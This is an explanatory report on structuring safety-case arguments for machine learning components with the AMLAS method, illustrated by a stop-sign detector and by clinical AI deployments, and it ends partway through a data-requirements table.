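# Development and Deployment Arguments in the Safety Case for a Machine Learning Component

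## Safety cases and learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control require one. The developer writes the safety case, and certification authorities and independent assessors decide whether they believe it.

Safety-critical systems can now include machine learning (ML) components, which engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the safety case for an ML component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025)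 revised it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and applied it to a road-sign detector as a worked example. In AMLAS, the argument for an ML component has two parts, one about how engineers developed it and one about its deployment in the real system.

Safety in this sense depends on more than accuracy. If a detector misses a given share of road signs, whether that is safe depends on the vehicle's speed, the roads it uses, and what else on board can catch the mistake. Paterson and colleagues therefore hold that a safety claim about an ML component is meaningful only relative to a particular system, the component's role in it, the surroundings and the hazards.

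### The stop-sign detector

A video camera on an automated vehicle films the road ahead. Pre-processing software evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and shrinks each frame. The detector then does two things, at least conceptually. It finds the objects in the frame and puts a box around each, and it gives each box a label, such as "car" or "stop sign".

The boxes and labels go to an object database, which combines them with data from other sensors and keeps a running estimate of where each object is and where it is heading. The database has finite capacity, so it has to merge some entries and discard others. Decision software reads the database and chooses an action, and the brakes, accelerator and steering carry it out.

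The detector therefore never operates the brakes directly. It also has many chances to detect each sign, because the camera delivers a stream of frames as the vehicle approaches. Missing the sign in one frame may not matter if the decision software can pick it up from the next few. How many frames the software needs depends on the frame rate and its decision rule, so a sensible requirement on the detector has to start from facts about the rest of the vehicle.

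Two hazards drive the example. If the detector misses a stop sign, the vehicle may enter a junction at speed and collide with crossing traffic. If it reports a stop sign that isn't there, perhaps because a tree or an advertising board looked like one, the vehicle brakes for no reason. A car behind may then run into it, or swerve out to overtake. Engineers can usually reduce misses by making a detector readier to report signs, but at the price of more false reports, so they can't treat either hazard alone. (Paterson and colleagues turn both into numerical requirements, which are a matter for the development argument.)

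Some errors are less obvious. The detector can detect a real stop sign but report the wrong location. On a motorway, a stop sign may apply only to vehicles leaving at the next exit, and a vehicle that stops for it on the main carriageway could cause an accident. The detector can also misclassify a stop sign as a give-way sign, in which case the vehicle may not stop.

How often any of this happens depends on where and when the vehicle drives. Engineers specify the conditions in which they intend the system to operate as its operational design domain (ODD). According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), an ODD in SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, covers environmental, geographical and time limits and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver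 Capability* (2026) describes how a later standard, ISO 34503, sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. For the stop-sign vehicle, scenery would include junction layouts, environmental conditions would include rain and low sun, and dynamic elements would include the lorry that blocks the camera's view.

Writing a complete ODD is hard. Paterson and colleagues observe that engineers need a complete description to derive the right behaviour for the vehicle, and that how to assure completeness is still a research question. For example, engineers who don't think to list signs half covered by snow won't set a requirement for them.

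### Claims, evidence and Goal Structuring Notation

An argument, in the sense safety engineers use, is a connected series of claims meant to establish one overall claim. Each claim is a statement that could be true or false. Other claims support it, and at the bottom the support is evidence, such as a test report. In prose, a chain like this soon becomes impossible to follow, and a reader who disagrees with it struggles to say where. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing it instead. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company, publishes the current definition, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN has six main elements:

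| Element | Shape | Content | In the stop-sign case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The detector meets the safety requirements allocated to it |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning from a goal to the goals beneath it | Argue over development and deployment |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | The description of the operating environment |
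| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The vehicle's safety process identified the right requirements for the detector |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Why a measure taken in image pixels can represent a distance on the road |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The results of a requirements review |

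Two kinds of arrow join them. Solid-headed arrows mean "supported by" and run from a goal down to its sub-goals and evidence. Hollow-headed arrows mean "in context of" and attach the contexts, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because that would let a claim support itself.

In this notation, a context or an assumption applies to the entire argument below the point where it is attached, while a justification applies only to its own element. An assumption at the top of a safety case therefore underlies every claim about data, training and deployment beneath it, and if it turns out to be false, all those claims lose support. The assumption in the table is at the top of the detector's safety case. Hawkins and colleagues leave the evidence for it to the safety case of the whole vehicle, of which the detector's is a part.

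SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The notation helps because an assessor can point to a single claim and ask why anyone should believe it.

Much of the reasoning is the same from one ML component to the next, so AMLAS supplies it as argument patterns. A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks, which GSN marks with curly brackets. The top goal of the first AMLAS pattern is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". An engineer instantiates the pattern by replacing each blank with the details of a specific system. In the running example, "{ML component}" becomes "the object detection component", and a blank for the system description becomes a reference to a document, for which Paterson and colleagues use the hypothetical "System and architecture report 2.04". Some blanks are numbers, such as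 the number of branches when a pattern calls for one branch per performance requirement.

An argument pattern is easy to fill in, but an argument that worked for one system may be wrong for another that looks similar, and the finished diagram will look just as convincing. SCSC therefore expects a pattern's author to document when it applies and what work remains after someone has applied it.

### Examples in place of a specification

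The stop-sign detector is trained by supervised learning. Its developers collect a training set of *n* pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an image and each *y* is its correct answer, in this case a set of boxes and labels, usually added by hand. They assume that an unknown function *f* maps every image to its correct answer, and they look for a function *h* that approximates *f*. They define a loss function, which measures how far the output of *h* is from the correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters of *h* step by step to reduce the loss. They want *h* to generalise, meaning that it also works on images outside the training set. A single high-definition colour frame consists of about 6.2 million numbers (1920 × 1080 pixels in three colour channels), so any training set can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

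Conventional software assurance assumes that somebody has written down completely what the software should do. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, follows the V-model. Engineers refine safety requirements into a design and then into code down the left side of the V, verifying each step against the one before, and test the result at each level up the right side. Aviation software standards go further and require traceability in both directions, so that each line of code has a requirement to justify it. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) states that this is infeasible for a learned model. No requirement explains why a particular parameter has its value.

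In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) doubted that engineers could write the missing specification for perception tasks, and asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People can give partial rules for such a category (under nine feet tall, say) but need examples for the rest. The problem remains even for a stop sign, whose shape and colour are fixed by regulations, because the detector receives pixels and nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that the sign produces in glare, in fog or behind a branch.

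A training set cannot replace a specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that a specification covers a whole, possibly infinite, class of inputs, while a training set covers only the cases in it. The training set may not be representative, and even a representative one can contain few dangerous cases because those are rare. Successful training does not count as verification either, because it shows only that the component agrees with the examples the training algorithm optimised it to fit.

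Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what fraction of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods remains usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. With no specification but an implementation people can read, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remains usable. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the figures are 26% for verification and 97% for testing. A neural-network detector has neither a specification nor a readable implementation. In the earlier paper, Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units, such as the rule against reusing a variable name, don't apply to ML at all. The figures rest on the researchers' own judgement of which methods carry over, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general pattern that most tests treating the software as a closed box remain usable,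 while most methods that depend on reading it do not.

Those assessments are old, and the standards bodies have since responded. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) recounts how ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the V-model to AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification also calls for a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and the matching dataset requirements. The underlying difficulty remains. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote in its March 2024 concept paper that existing development assurance methods don't suit learning processes. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still warned that engineers may struggle to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from system to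 software, and added that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) argue in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that any assurance argument has to address the data explicitly, because the data encode the requirements that developers want the model to embody. This is consistent with the objection that a training set is not a specification. Because the data are a poor substitute for one, engineers need separate requirements for the data and a separate argument that the data meet them.

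Engineers build a learned detector knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. They can estimate its error rate, but only with a statistical guarantee. Salay and colleagues note that even a perfect estimate of the long-run rate may not match the error rate one vehicle experiences over a finite number of frames.

### Model, component and the six stages of AMLAS

The ML model is the learned function itself, *h* in the notation above. The ML component is that model together with the hardware and software it runs on, as one part of a larger system. (Salay and colleagues use "ML component" for the trained model alone.) A component can be unsafe even if its model is accurate. For example, a network might find every stop sign in a test set on a desktop computer, yet take so long to process each frame on the vehicle's own processor that the vehicle has passed the junction before the network detects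 the sign.

AMLAS follows the path from one to the other. Ashmore and his co-authors had described the ML lifecycle in four stages, from data management through learning and verification to deployment, and AMLAS puts two stages about requirements in front of them:

1. In *ML safety assurance scoping*, engineers work out which of the system's safety requirements the ML component must meet, and state them without reference to any ML technique or metric.
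2. In *ML safety requirements assurance*, they translate those into measurable requirements on the model and justify the translation.
3. In *data management*, they specify, collect and check the data for training, testing and verification.
4. In *model learning*, they train candidate models and test them internally.
5. In *model verification*, they check that the chosen model meets its safety requirements on inputs absent from the training data.
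6. In *model deployment*, they integrate the model into the system and gather evidence that the safety requirements still hold there.

At the end of each stage, the team instantiates an argument pattern, and together the instantiated patterns form the component's safety case. The assurance work runs alongside development and is iterative. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, the team may have to collect more foggy images or reconsider the model's requirements for fog.

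Hawkins and colleagues wrote the method primarily for offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model before release and it does not keep learning in operation. They thought other kinds of ML might benefit from parts of it, especially the guidance on requirements and data. Paterson and colleagues add that they are concerned with traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than generative systems like large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) introduced AMLAS-RL, the adaptation needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Stages 3 and 4 are less clearly separated there, because the reward function that developers construct in stage 4 influences which situations the model explores, and therefore the data that they are supposed to have settled in stage 3.

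## How the safety claim is divided in two, and when the division is valid

The safety case for an ML component starts from one claim (G1.1 in AMLAS), that the component satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment. The team states this claim at the end of the scoping stage, before translating anything into ML terms.

Four contexts fix what the claim means:

- C1.1 describes the operating environment, which for the stop-sign vehicle is its ODD.
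- C1.2 describes the system and its architecture, including the camera, object database and decision software around the detector.
- C1.3 describes the ML component itself: its role, its scope and its interfaces.
- C1.4 lists the safety requirements allocated to the component.

These contexts depend on one another. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to consider redundancy when they allocate requirements, because a conventional component that can catch the detector's mistakes may justify a less demanding requirement on the detector. A human supervisor can have the same effect, although people tend to defer to automated systems. If the manufacturer later removes the backup sensor, C1.2 changes and the requirements in C1.4 may no longer be strict enough, even though the detector is unchanged.

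The assumption A1.1, that the vehicle's safety process has identified the right requirements for the detector, covers this risk.

Strategy S1.1 then divides the argument into two branches. The first covers the component's development, starting with the translation of its allocated requirements into ML safety requirements. The second covers its deployment, which is stage 6 of AMLAS.

### How the claim joins the safety case of the whole vehicle

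The evidence for A1.1 belongs in the vehicle's safety case. The York researchers cover requirements above the component level in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022), which describes how to build the safety case for a complete autonomous system.

SACE begins with the whole vehicle and works downward in tiers. At the top, engineers write a safe operating concept, which specifies what the vehicle must do to control its hazards. For example, it might require the vehicle to stop at every applicable stop sign. At the next tier, they design the main subsystems and write requirements for each. Perception might have to report every applicable stop sign early enough for the vehicle to brake. At the tier below that, they write requirements for the detector, the database and the sensors.

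At every tier, the safety case needs to claim that the new requirements capture the intent of those above, that the design satisfies those new requirements, and that engineers have dealt with any hazardous failures the design introduces. Once a component needs no further breakdown, its developers can build it, and if it uses machine learning, they may assure it with AMLAS. G1.1 then supplies the claim that the detector satisfies its requirements. A1.1 corresponds to the claim about intent, which the vehicle's safety case must support with its own evidence.

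Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues want that evidence to explain why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. A link in a requirements database isn't sufficient. They expect this explanation to be harder to give for autonomous systems than for conventional ones, partly because so much about a complex environment is implicit. For example, a human driver told to obey stop signs already knows that a sign lying in the back of a lorry doesn't count.

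The allocation can also change during the project. If a bought-in component cannot meet its requirement, engineers may alter the design and reallocate the requirements. They might add a map of known stop signs and lower the detector's requirement. They must check A1.1 again after each such change.

SACE divides its top-level argument differently. One branch claims that the vehicle is safe inside its defined operating context, and the other that it remains safe outside it. The top claim covers the vehicle's entire operational life, but all the activities in SACE take place before the vehicle enters operation, and the guidance doesn't cover operational safety management. A deployment argument for the detector therefore needs support from beyond the SACE safety case to show what will happen once the vehicle is on the road.

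### Why engineers argue development and deployment separately

GSN has an element for justifying a strategy, but Paterson and colleagues don't attach one to S1.1, so the reader has to look for the reasons for the split in the rest of the method.

The most basic reason for the division is that the two arguments concern different objects, the ML model and the ML component, and each needs its own evidence. Engineers can test the model on any computer that holds it and the images, whereas the component depends on a particular chip, camera and the software that acts on its output. Engineers can't learn from labelled photographs whether the camera drops frames when it overheats. They can find out from a month of test drives, but those drives will include too few stop signs in fog to establish a detection rate for those conditions.

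The work is also usually divided among different people. ML developers choose the data and train the model. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a separate assurance team collect the verification data and withhold it from the developers until the model is final. The engineers who build the vehicle integrate the model, and whoever runs the vehicle does the monitoring.

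The two arguments also tend to fail for different reasons and need different repairs. If the detector misses signs half covered by snow, the developers need more snowy images. If it works on the images but receives them too late, the integrators need a faster connection. The separation isn't perfect, though. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a network may prove too large for the vehicle's hardware, and fixing that deployment problem means developing another model.

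When the safety claim is divided, two teams can each complete their own argument and still leave something unchecked, such as whether the images in the test set look like those from the vehicle's camera.

### The boundary is not the release date

In AMLAS, the deployment stage begins before release. It includes testing the component inside the system, and most of that testing happens before anyone relies on the system. Hawkins and colleagues list simulation, tests with the real hardware connected to a simulated environment (hardware-in-the-loop testing), and shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real environment while an established one stays in control. One of their examples is a six-month hospital trial of a retinal diagnosis system, during which clinicians still make every decision. In another, experienced drivers try out a lane-following system on test tracks before it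 is used on public roads.

Development can likewise continue after release, since engineers retrain models. Each argument therefore has work on both sides of the date:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Development argument | Training the detector and verifying it on unseen images | Retraining it for an update and verifying the new version |
| Deployment argument | Testing it on the vehicle's hardware, on a track and in shadow operation | Monitoring it and responding when a deployment assumption fails |

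An updated model needs both arguments again. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to the initial installation and to every later update.

### Five premises

Suppose that a team has completed both arguments for the stop-sign detector. It follows that the detector adds no more than an acceptable amount of risk in use only if five premises hold. AMLAS spreads them over A1.1 and its later patterns, and it helps to have them in one place:

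1. *Allocation*: if the component meets its allocated requirements, and the rest of the system meets its own, the component's contribution to risk is acceptable.
2. *Translation*: any model that meets the ML safety requirements also meets the allocated requirements, given the system around it.
3. *Verification*: the model meets the ML safety requirements over all the inputs they cover.
4. *Transfer*: the deployed component behaves as the tested model did.
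5. *Operation*: in use, the deployment assumptions hold, or the system handles departures from them safely.

Verification establishes that the tested model meets the ML requirements, and transfer extends this result to the component on the vehicle. Translation links the ML requirements to the component's allocated requirements, so the component also meets those under the stated conditions. The operation premise extends this to actual driving, and the allocation premise is that the risk is acceptable if the component meets its allocated requirements. The development argument covers translation and verification, the deployment argument covers transfer and operation, and the vehicle's safety case covers allocation.

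G1.1, read literally, doesn't need the allocation premise, because a detector can satisfy its allocated requirements even if they are the wrong ones. The premise is needed to conclude that the vehicle is safe, since G1.1 supports that conclusion only if the requirements are right.

Each premise is necessary in the sense that the other four can hold while the vehicle is dangerous.

**Without allocation.** In the worked example, Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find stop signs within 80 metres of the vehicle. Suppose the engineers chose this distance for a top speed of 50 km/h. On a slippery road where the vehicle can slow by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs about 32 metres to stop from that speed. If its routes turn out to include a road where it drives at 80 km/h, it needs about 82 metres under the same conditions, plus the distance it travels before braking.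 The detector can then meet its requirement in every frame while the vehicle still fails to stop at the line.

Paterson and colleagues describe a similar case with a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After its deployment, the team discovered hazardous conditions that the original hazard analysis had missed. In one, the software correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little on the tissue map. A requirement on classification accuracy alone would not have prevented this error.

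**Without translation.** In the stop-sign example, the allocated requirements include locating each sign to within 1.2 metres, but the ML requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This metric combines missed signs, false reports and the fit of the boxes in one score. It measures fit by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the vehicle estimates distance from a sign's apparent size, and the detector draws a box 22 pixels square around a sign that is 20 pixels square and 80 metres away. The IoU is 20² ÷ 22², or about 0.83, which would usually count as a good fit. But the box is 10% too wide, so the vehicle places the sign at about 73 metres, an error roughly six times the permitted 1.2 metres.

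Paterson and colleagues recognise that this step needs justification. They propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that an IoU bad enough to violate the precision requirement also violates the distance requirement. As worded, that check would show that a detector with accurate distances also has good boxes. The translation premise requires the converse, that a detector with good enough boxes always has accurate distances.

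Without verification, an overall score can hide a failure in one of the conditions that the requirements cover. If one test image in 25 shows dense fog, and the detector finds 97% of signs in the other images but only 50% in the fog, its overall detection rate is just over 95%, which appears to meet a 95% requirement. But if the ODD permits driving in dense fog, the vehicle will miss half the signs in individual frames there, and a miss in one frame is likely to be repeated in the next. Paterson and colleagues therefore vary the fog separately. In their illustrative plot, the detector falls below its required precision once the fog passes 0.5 on their scale, so the claim holds only if normal operation stays below that level.

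Test results from development may not transfer to the vehicle. Developers often train a model with one software library and run it on the vehicle with a lighter one, such as TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite in the stop-sign example. The conversion stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision, which may make its outputs less accurate. A detector that found 96% of signs on the developers' machines might find 93% after conversion. The test report would still be correct for the original model, but not for the one on the vehicle. For this reason, Paterson and colleagues have engineers repeat the verification on the deployment hardware.

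**Without operation.** Even if everything is in order at release, a garage may later replace a cracked camera with a different model, or a town may start to use stop signs with flashing borders. The detector has not changed, but it now receives images unlike those in its tests. Picardi and colleagues recommend monitoring the environment, the inputs and the model's internal workings as well as its outputs. The premise requires both a monitor and a safe response from the vehicle when the monitor finds a problem.

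No team can be certain of all five premises. If each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. If the team spends its whole budget on verification and cuts the doubt about that premise to 0.1%, the total could still be about 8%. More testing of the model does little to strengthen a safety case whose main doubts concern the allocation or the hardware.

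### Test results and use in hospitals

Results have failed to carry over in real hospitals. Epic, an American maker of health-record software, supplies a model that warns clinicians when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), version 1 was a regression model with fixed coefficients, so hospitals using it ran the same function. Researchers evaluated it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing achieves an AUC of 0.5.

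Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that at one large academic centre the AUC was 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

A hospital that relied on a figure of 0.83 from elsewhere could therefore have installed a model that did no better than chance on its own patients. Because the model did not change, the differences in performance must come from the patients, the records, local practice or the evaluations. The evaluations may explain part of the spread, since researchers can score such a model per patient or per prediction and can define sepsis in different ways.

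Epic released version 2 in November 2022 and had it trained locally, so the model itself differs between sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covered 227,091 inpatient stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement, but performance still varied considerably between institutions, staff faced a high burden of alerts, and only a low proportion of them were correct.

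A model can have a high AUC and a low share of correct alerts because sepsis is uncommon. If 5 patients in 100 have sepsis, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others raises 4 correct alerts and about 14 false ones. This is a failure of translation, because an AUC target doesn't guarantee alerts that nurses can act on. The researchers advised each hospital to validate the model locally and to plan how staff will handle false alerts.

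Performance can also change within one hospital. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical AI systems at a single institution after they had passed validation. The performance of every system came to differ materially from its validated performance, although nobody had changed the systems' parameters, input features or intended use. This points to the operation premise, because the conditions around the unchanged models had shifted.

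In an older case from Thailand, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, they observed the system in use and interviewed nurses across eleven clinics. They identified several social and environmental factors that affected the model's performance and the nurses' work. Observation and interviews are good for finding such factors, but they can't establish how often the system is wrong.

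A screening system can be accurate despite difficulties in clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study that analysed 7,651 patients screened in a national programme in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists also reviewed every image as a safety measure, so the study is stronger evidence for using the system with that review than for using it alone.

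Shadow operation can expose a drop in performance before anyone depends on the system. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) describes a test of software that searches clinical notes for harmful immune reactions to treatment. The software ran silently from May to July 2025 on 884 notes and performed worse than it had on past records. The paper attributes the drop to changes in how clinicians wrote notes and in the mix of patients. The software's assessment of severity matched human review in 62% of notes. In AMLAS terms, these results are deployment evidence, although the software was not yet guiding anyone's care.

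### Other ways to divide the claim

AMLAS's two branches developed from an earlier structure with four. Picardi and colleagues made one claim that the model meets its ML safety requirements and separate claims about integration, monitoring and updates. All four supported a claim that the system adequately manages the component's contribution to safety. They worked out the argument for the model in detail and left deployment largely to future research. AMLAS later grouped integration and monitoring under deployment. The older structure makes updates visible as a separate source of risk, whereas a team using AMLAS has to remember to repeat the relevant stages after an update.

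Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London safety consultancy Adelard, divided the argument by time instead. Their templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory begin with the claim that an autonomous system is acceptably safe. They first argue that the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour, then claim that the system meets those requirements at deployment and will continue to meet them. They compare this structure with the three-part safety case common in UK defence, which covers requirements, safety by design and safety in service.

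Under this division, a hardware test completed before release goes in the same branch as the training evidence. The division suits an authority that must approve a system on a set date and supervise it afterwards. It also makes the transfer premise easier to overlook, because no branch specifically covers the step from tested model to deployed component. Bloomfield and colleagues list the assurance of ML platforms and implementations among the significant issues that their templates don't fully address.

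Their template for an ML-based sensor is structured more like AMLAS, with one branch for the development process and another for real and simulated trials, but its logic is different. In AMLAS, each argument supplies premises that the other lacks, so excellent test results can't make up for missing integration evidence. In the sensor template, both branches support the same claim about how well the sensor recognises objects. Evidence from development gives an assessor an initial degree of belief in that claim, and trials then raise or lower it. A long, successful trial can therefore partly compensate for a thin record of how the developers chose their data.

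This makes better use of mixed evidence, but somebody has to justify the method of combining it, which Bloomfield and colleagues regard as one of the hardest parts of the argument. Developers may report average precision on a public dataset, while a trial records how many times a safety driver had to take over, and no simple formula converts one into the other.

A safety case can also divide its argument according to the definition of acceptable risk. In the UK, a risk is typically acceptable if it is tolerable and also as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which requires developers to reduce it further unless the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit. The argument then has one branch for each condition. The team claims in the first branch, with a stated statistical confidence, that the detector's error rate is below a fixed target, and in the second that it has taken every reasonably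 practicable measure to reduce errors.

The two conditions are independent. The best detector that anyone can reasonably build might still miss too many stop signs, and a detector that meets its target might have a weakness that its developers could easily fix. The conditions also need different evidence. Tests on unseen images can support the claim that the detector meets its numerical target, while records of the models and training methods that the developers tried can show whether they overlooked an easy improvement. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Monitoring the detector in use is relevant to both conditions, because it can reveal that the detector is operating in situations the tests didn't cover and can supply data for a better model. A team can use this division within the AMLAS one by checking, for both development and deployment, whether the work meets the target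 and whether a reasonable improvement remains.

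## The development argument

The development branch of the safety case covers stages 2 to 5 of AMLAS. Its top claim, G2.1, is that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to the component. Two claims support G2.1. G2.3, which corresponds to the translation premise, is that the ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated requirements. G2.2, which corresponds to the verification premise, is that the model meets those ML safety requirements.

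### The stop-sign requirements

Paterson and colleagues begin with how many stop signs a careful and competent human driver would miss in, say, 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of stop signs along the way gives an acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The frame rate and the decision software's rule then determine in how many frames the detector has to find the sign, and the vehicle's speed and braking determine how far away. The example ends up with three allocated requirements:

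- **SR1:** when a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the detector finds it, in the correct location, in 95% of frames.
- **SR2:** the probability of reporting a stop sign on the route where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** the detector places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR2 relies heavily on the rest of the vehicle. At 30 frames a second, a 1% chance of a false report in each frame comes to 18 false reports a minute, so the decision software has to ignore reports that appear in only a frame or two.

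When engineers translate these requirements for the model in stage 2, AMLAS expects at least one requirement on performance, such as a minimum accuracy, and at least one on robustness, meaning that the model still performs well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The example has one of each:

- **MLR1:** the mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90.
- **MLR2:** the detector meets MLR1 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obscuration (up to 50%) and three levels of damage.

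The evidence for G2.3 comes from expert reviews or from simulation, in which engineers build a system that meets the ML requirements and observe what happens in a set of scenarios. The simulated detector should only just meet the requirements, because G2.3 has to hold for any model that meets them. Simulating a typical good detector would show only that good detectors are safe.

The usual weakness at this stage is a convenient metric that leaves out something important for safety. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign. Misreading it as 70 mph is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, but ordinary classification accuracy counts each as one error.

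### A detector that passes MLR1 and fails SR1

A detector gives every box a confidence score, and engineers choose a threshold below which the vehicle ignores the box. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds at that threshold, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision combines the results at every threshold into one number, the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*:

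AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision over all object classes. When stop signs are the only class, the two are the same.

Suppose a detector has perfect precision up to 93% recall and never detects the remaining 7% of signs. Its average precision is 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 0 = 0.93, above the 0.90 in MLR1. If each test frame shows one stop sign within 80 metres, the detector misses the sign in 7% of frames, but SR1 allows only 5%. Changing the threshold cannot help, because the detector doesn't find those signs at any threshold.

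Precision can't exceed 1, so average precision can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. A score of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that the detector can find at least 90% of signs at some threshold. Raising the requirement to 0.95 would rule out this detector, but it wouldn't establish how well a detector performs at the single threshold the vehicle will use, because average precision summarises performance across all thresholds. A detector with an average precision of 0.98 can still miss a fifth of the signs if its threshold is too high.

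SR3 has a similar problem, because MLR1 doesn't specify how much a box must overlap the real sign to count as correct. In the earlier example of a sign 20 pixels wide and 80 metres away, the box would have to be accurate to within about 0.3 of a pixel to meet SR3. Hardly any detector could be that accurate from one frame, so the engineers would need a map, another sensor or a different SR3.

Paterson and colleagues do require the team to justify the figure of 0.90 by showing that a detector meeting it satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3, which would expose these gaps. The counterexample proves that nobody can show this for SR1. Paterson and colleagues also write that a single threshold value is rarely enough for safety, and they list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned that relying too much on one measure tends to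 produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

The simplest fix is to write the ML requirements for the threshold that the vehicle will use. They would require recall of at least 95% within 80 metres, false reports in fewer than 1% of frames without a stop sign, and a limit on the position error. Mean average precision would remain useful for comparing models. Paterson and colleagues compare their candidate models by misses and false reports later in the example, so a team that followed it to the end would probably reject the 93% detector. However, that decision would be based on SR1, with no contribution from MLR1.

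The justification for MLR2 must instead show that its list of conditions is long enough. All six features describe the weather, the light or the state of the scene. Hawkins and colleagues also want engineers to consider the known failure modes of the technology. The list omits a dirty lens and a vibrating camera, as well as snow.

### How the data and training arguments attach to the main claim

The argument for G2.2 divides into performance (G2.4) and robustness (G2.5), with a branch for each requirement, and every branch ends in verification evidence. The arguments about data and training are separate from these branches and attach to G2.2 at assurance claim points (ACPs), which appear in the diagrams as small black squares.

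An ACP marks a point where the argument relies on something that the reader needs a reason to trust. G2.2 relies on a particular model and particular data, which the pattern gives as context. The ACP on the data leads to a separate argument that the data are sufficient (G3.1), and the ACP on the model leads to one that the team developed the model adequately (G4.1).

Suppose the detector finds 97% of the signs in the verification images, and an assessor then discovers that the developers had trained it on some of the same images. G3.1 is now in doubt, and the 97% is much weaker evidence. Good data can't make up for bad results, so a detector that finds only 90% of the signs fails however carefully the team collected its images. AMLAS has no formula for how much a weak data argument should reduce confidence in G2.2, so the assessor has to judge.

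### Data management

G3.1 has two parts. G3.2 is the claim that the data requirements are good enough to make a satisfactory model possible, and G3.3 is the claim that the data meet those requirements. Hawkins and colleagues word G3.2 cautiously because no data set can guarantee that the resulting model will be safe.

The requirements concern four properties, which come from Ashmore and colleagues. Data are *relevant* if they match the intended operating conditions, and *complete* if they cover the whole range of those conditions in suitable combinations. They are *accurate* if the measurements and labels reflect reality. *Balance* is about the proportions within the data set itself, such as the number of images of each type of sign. The stop-sign example has five data requirements:

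| | Property | Requirement | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Relevance | The images are representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Uses a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
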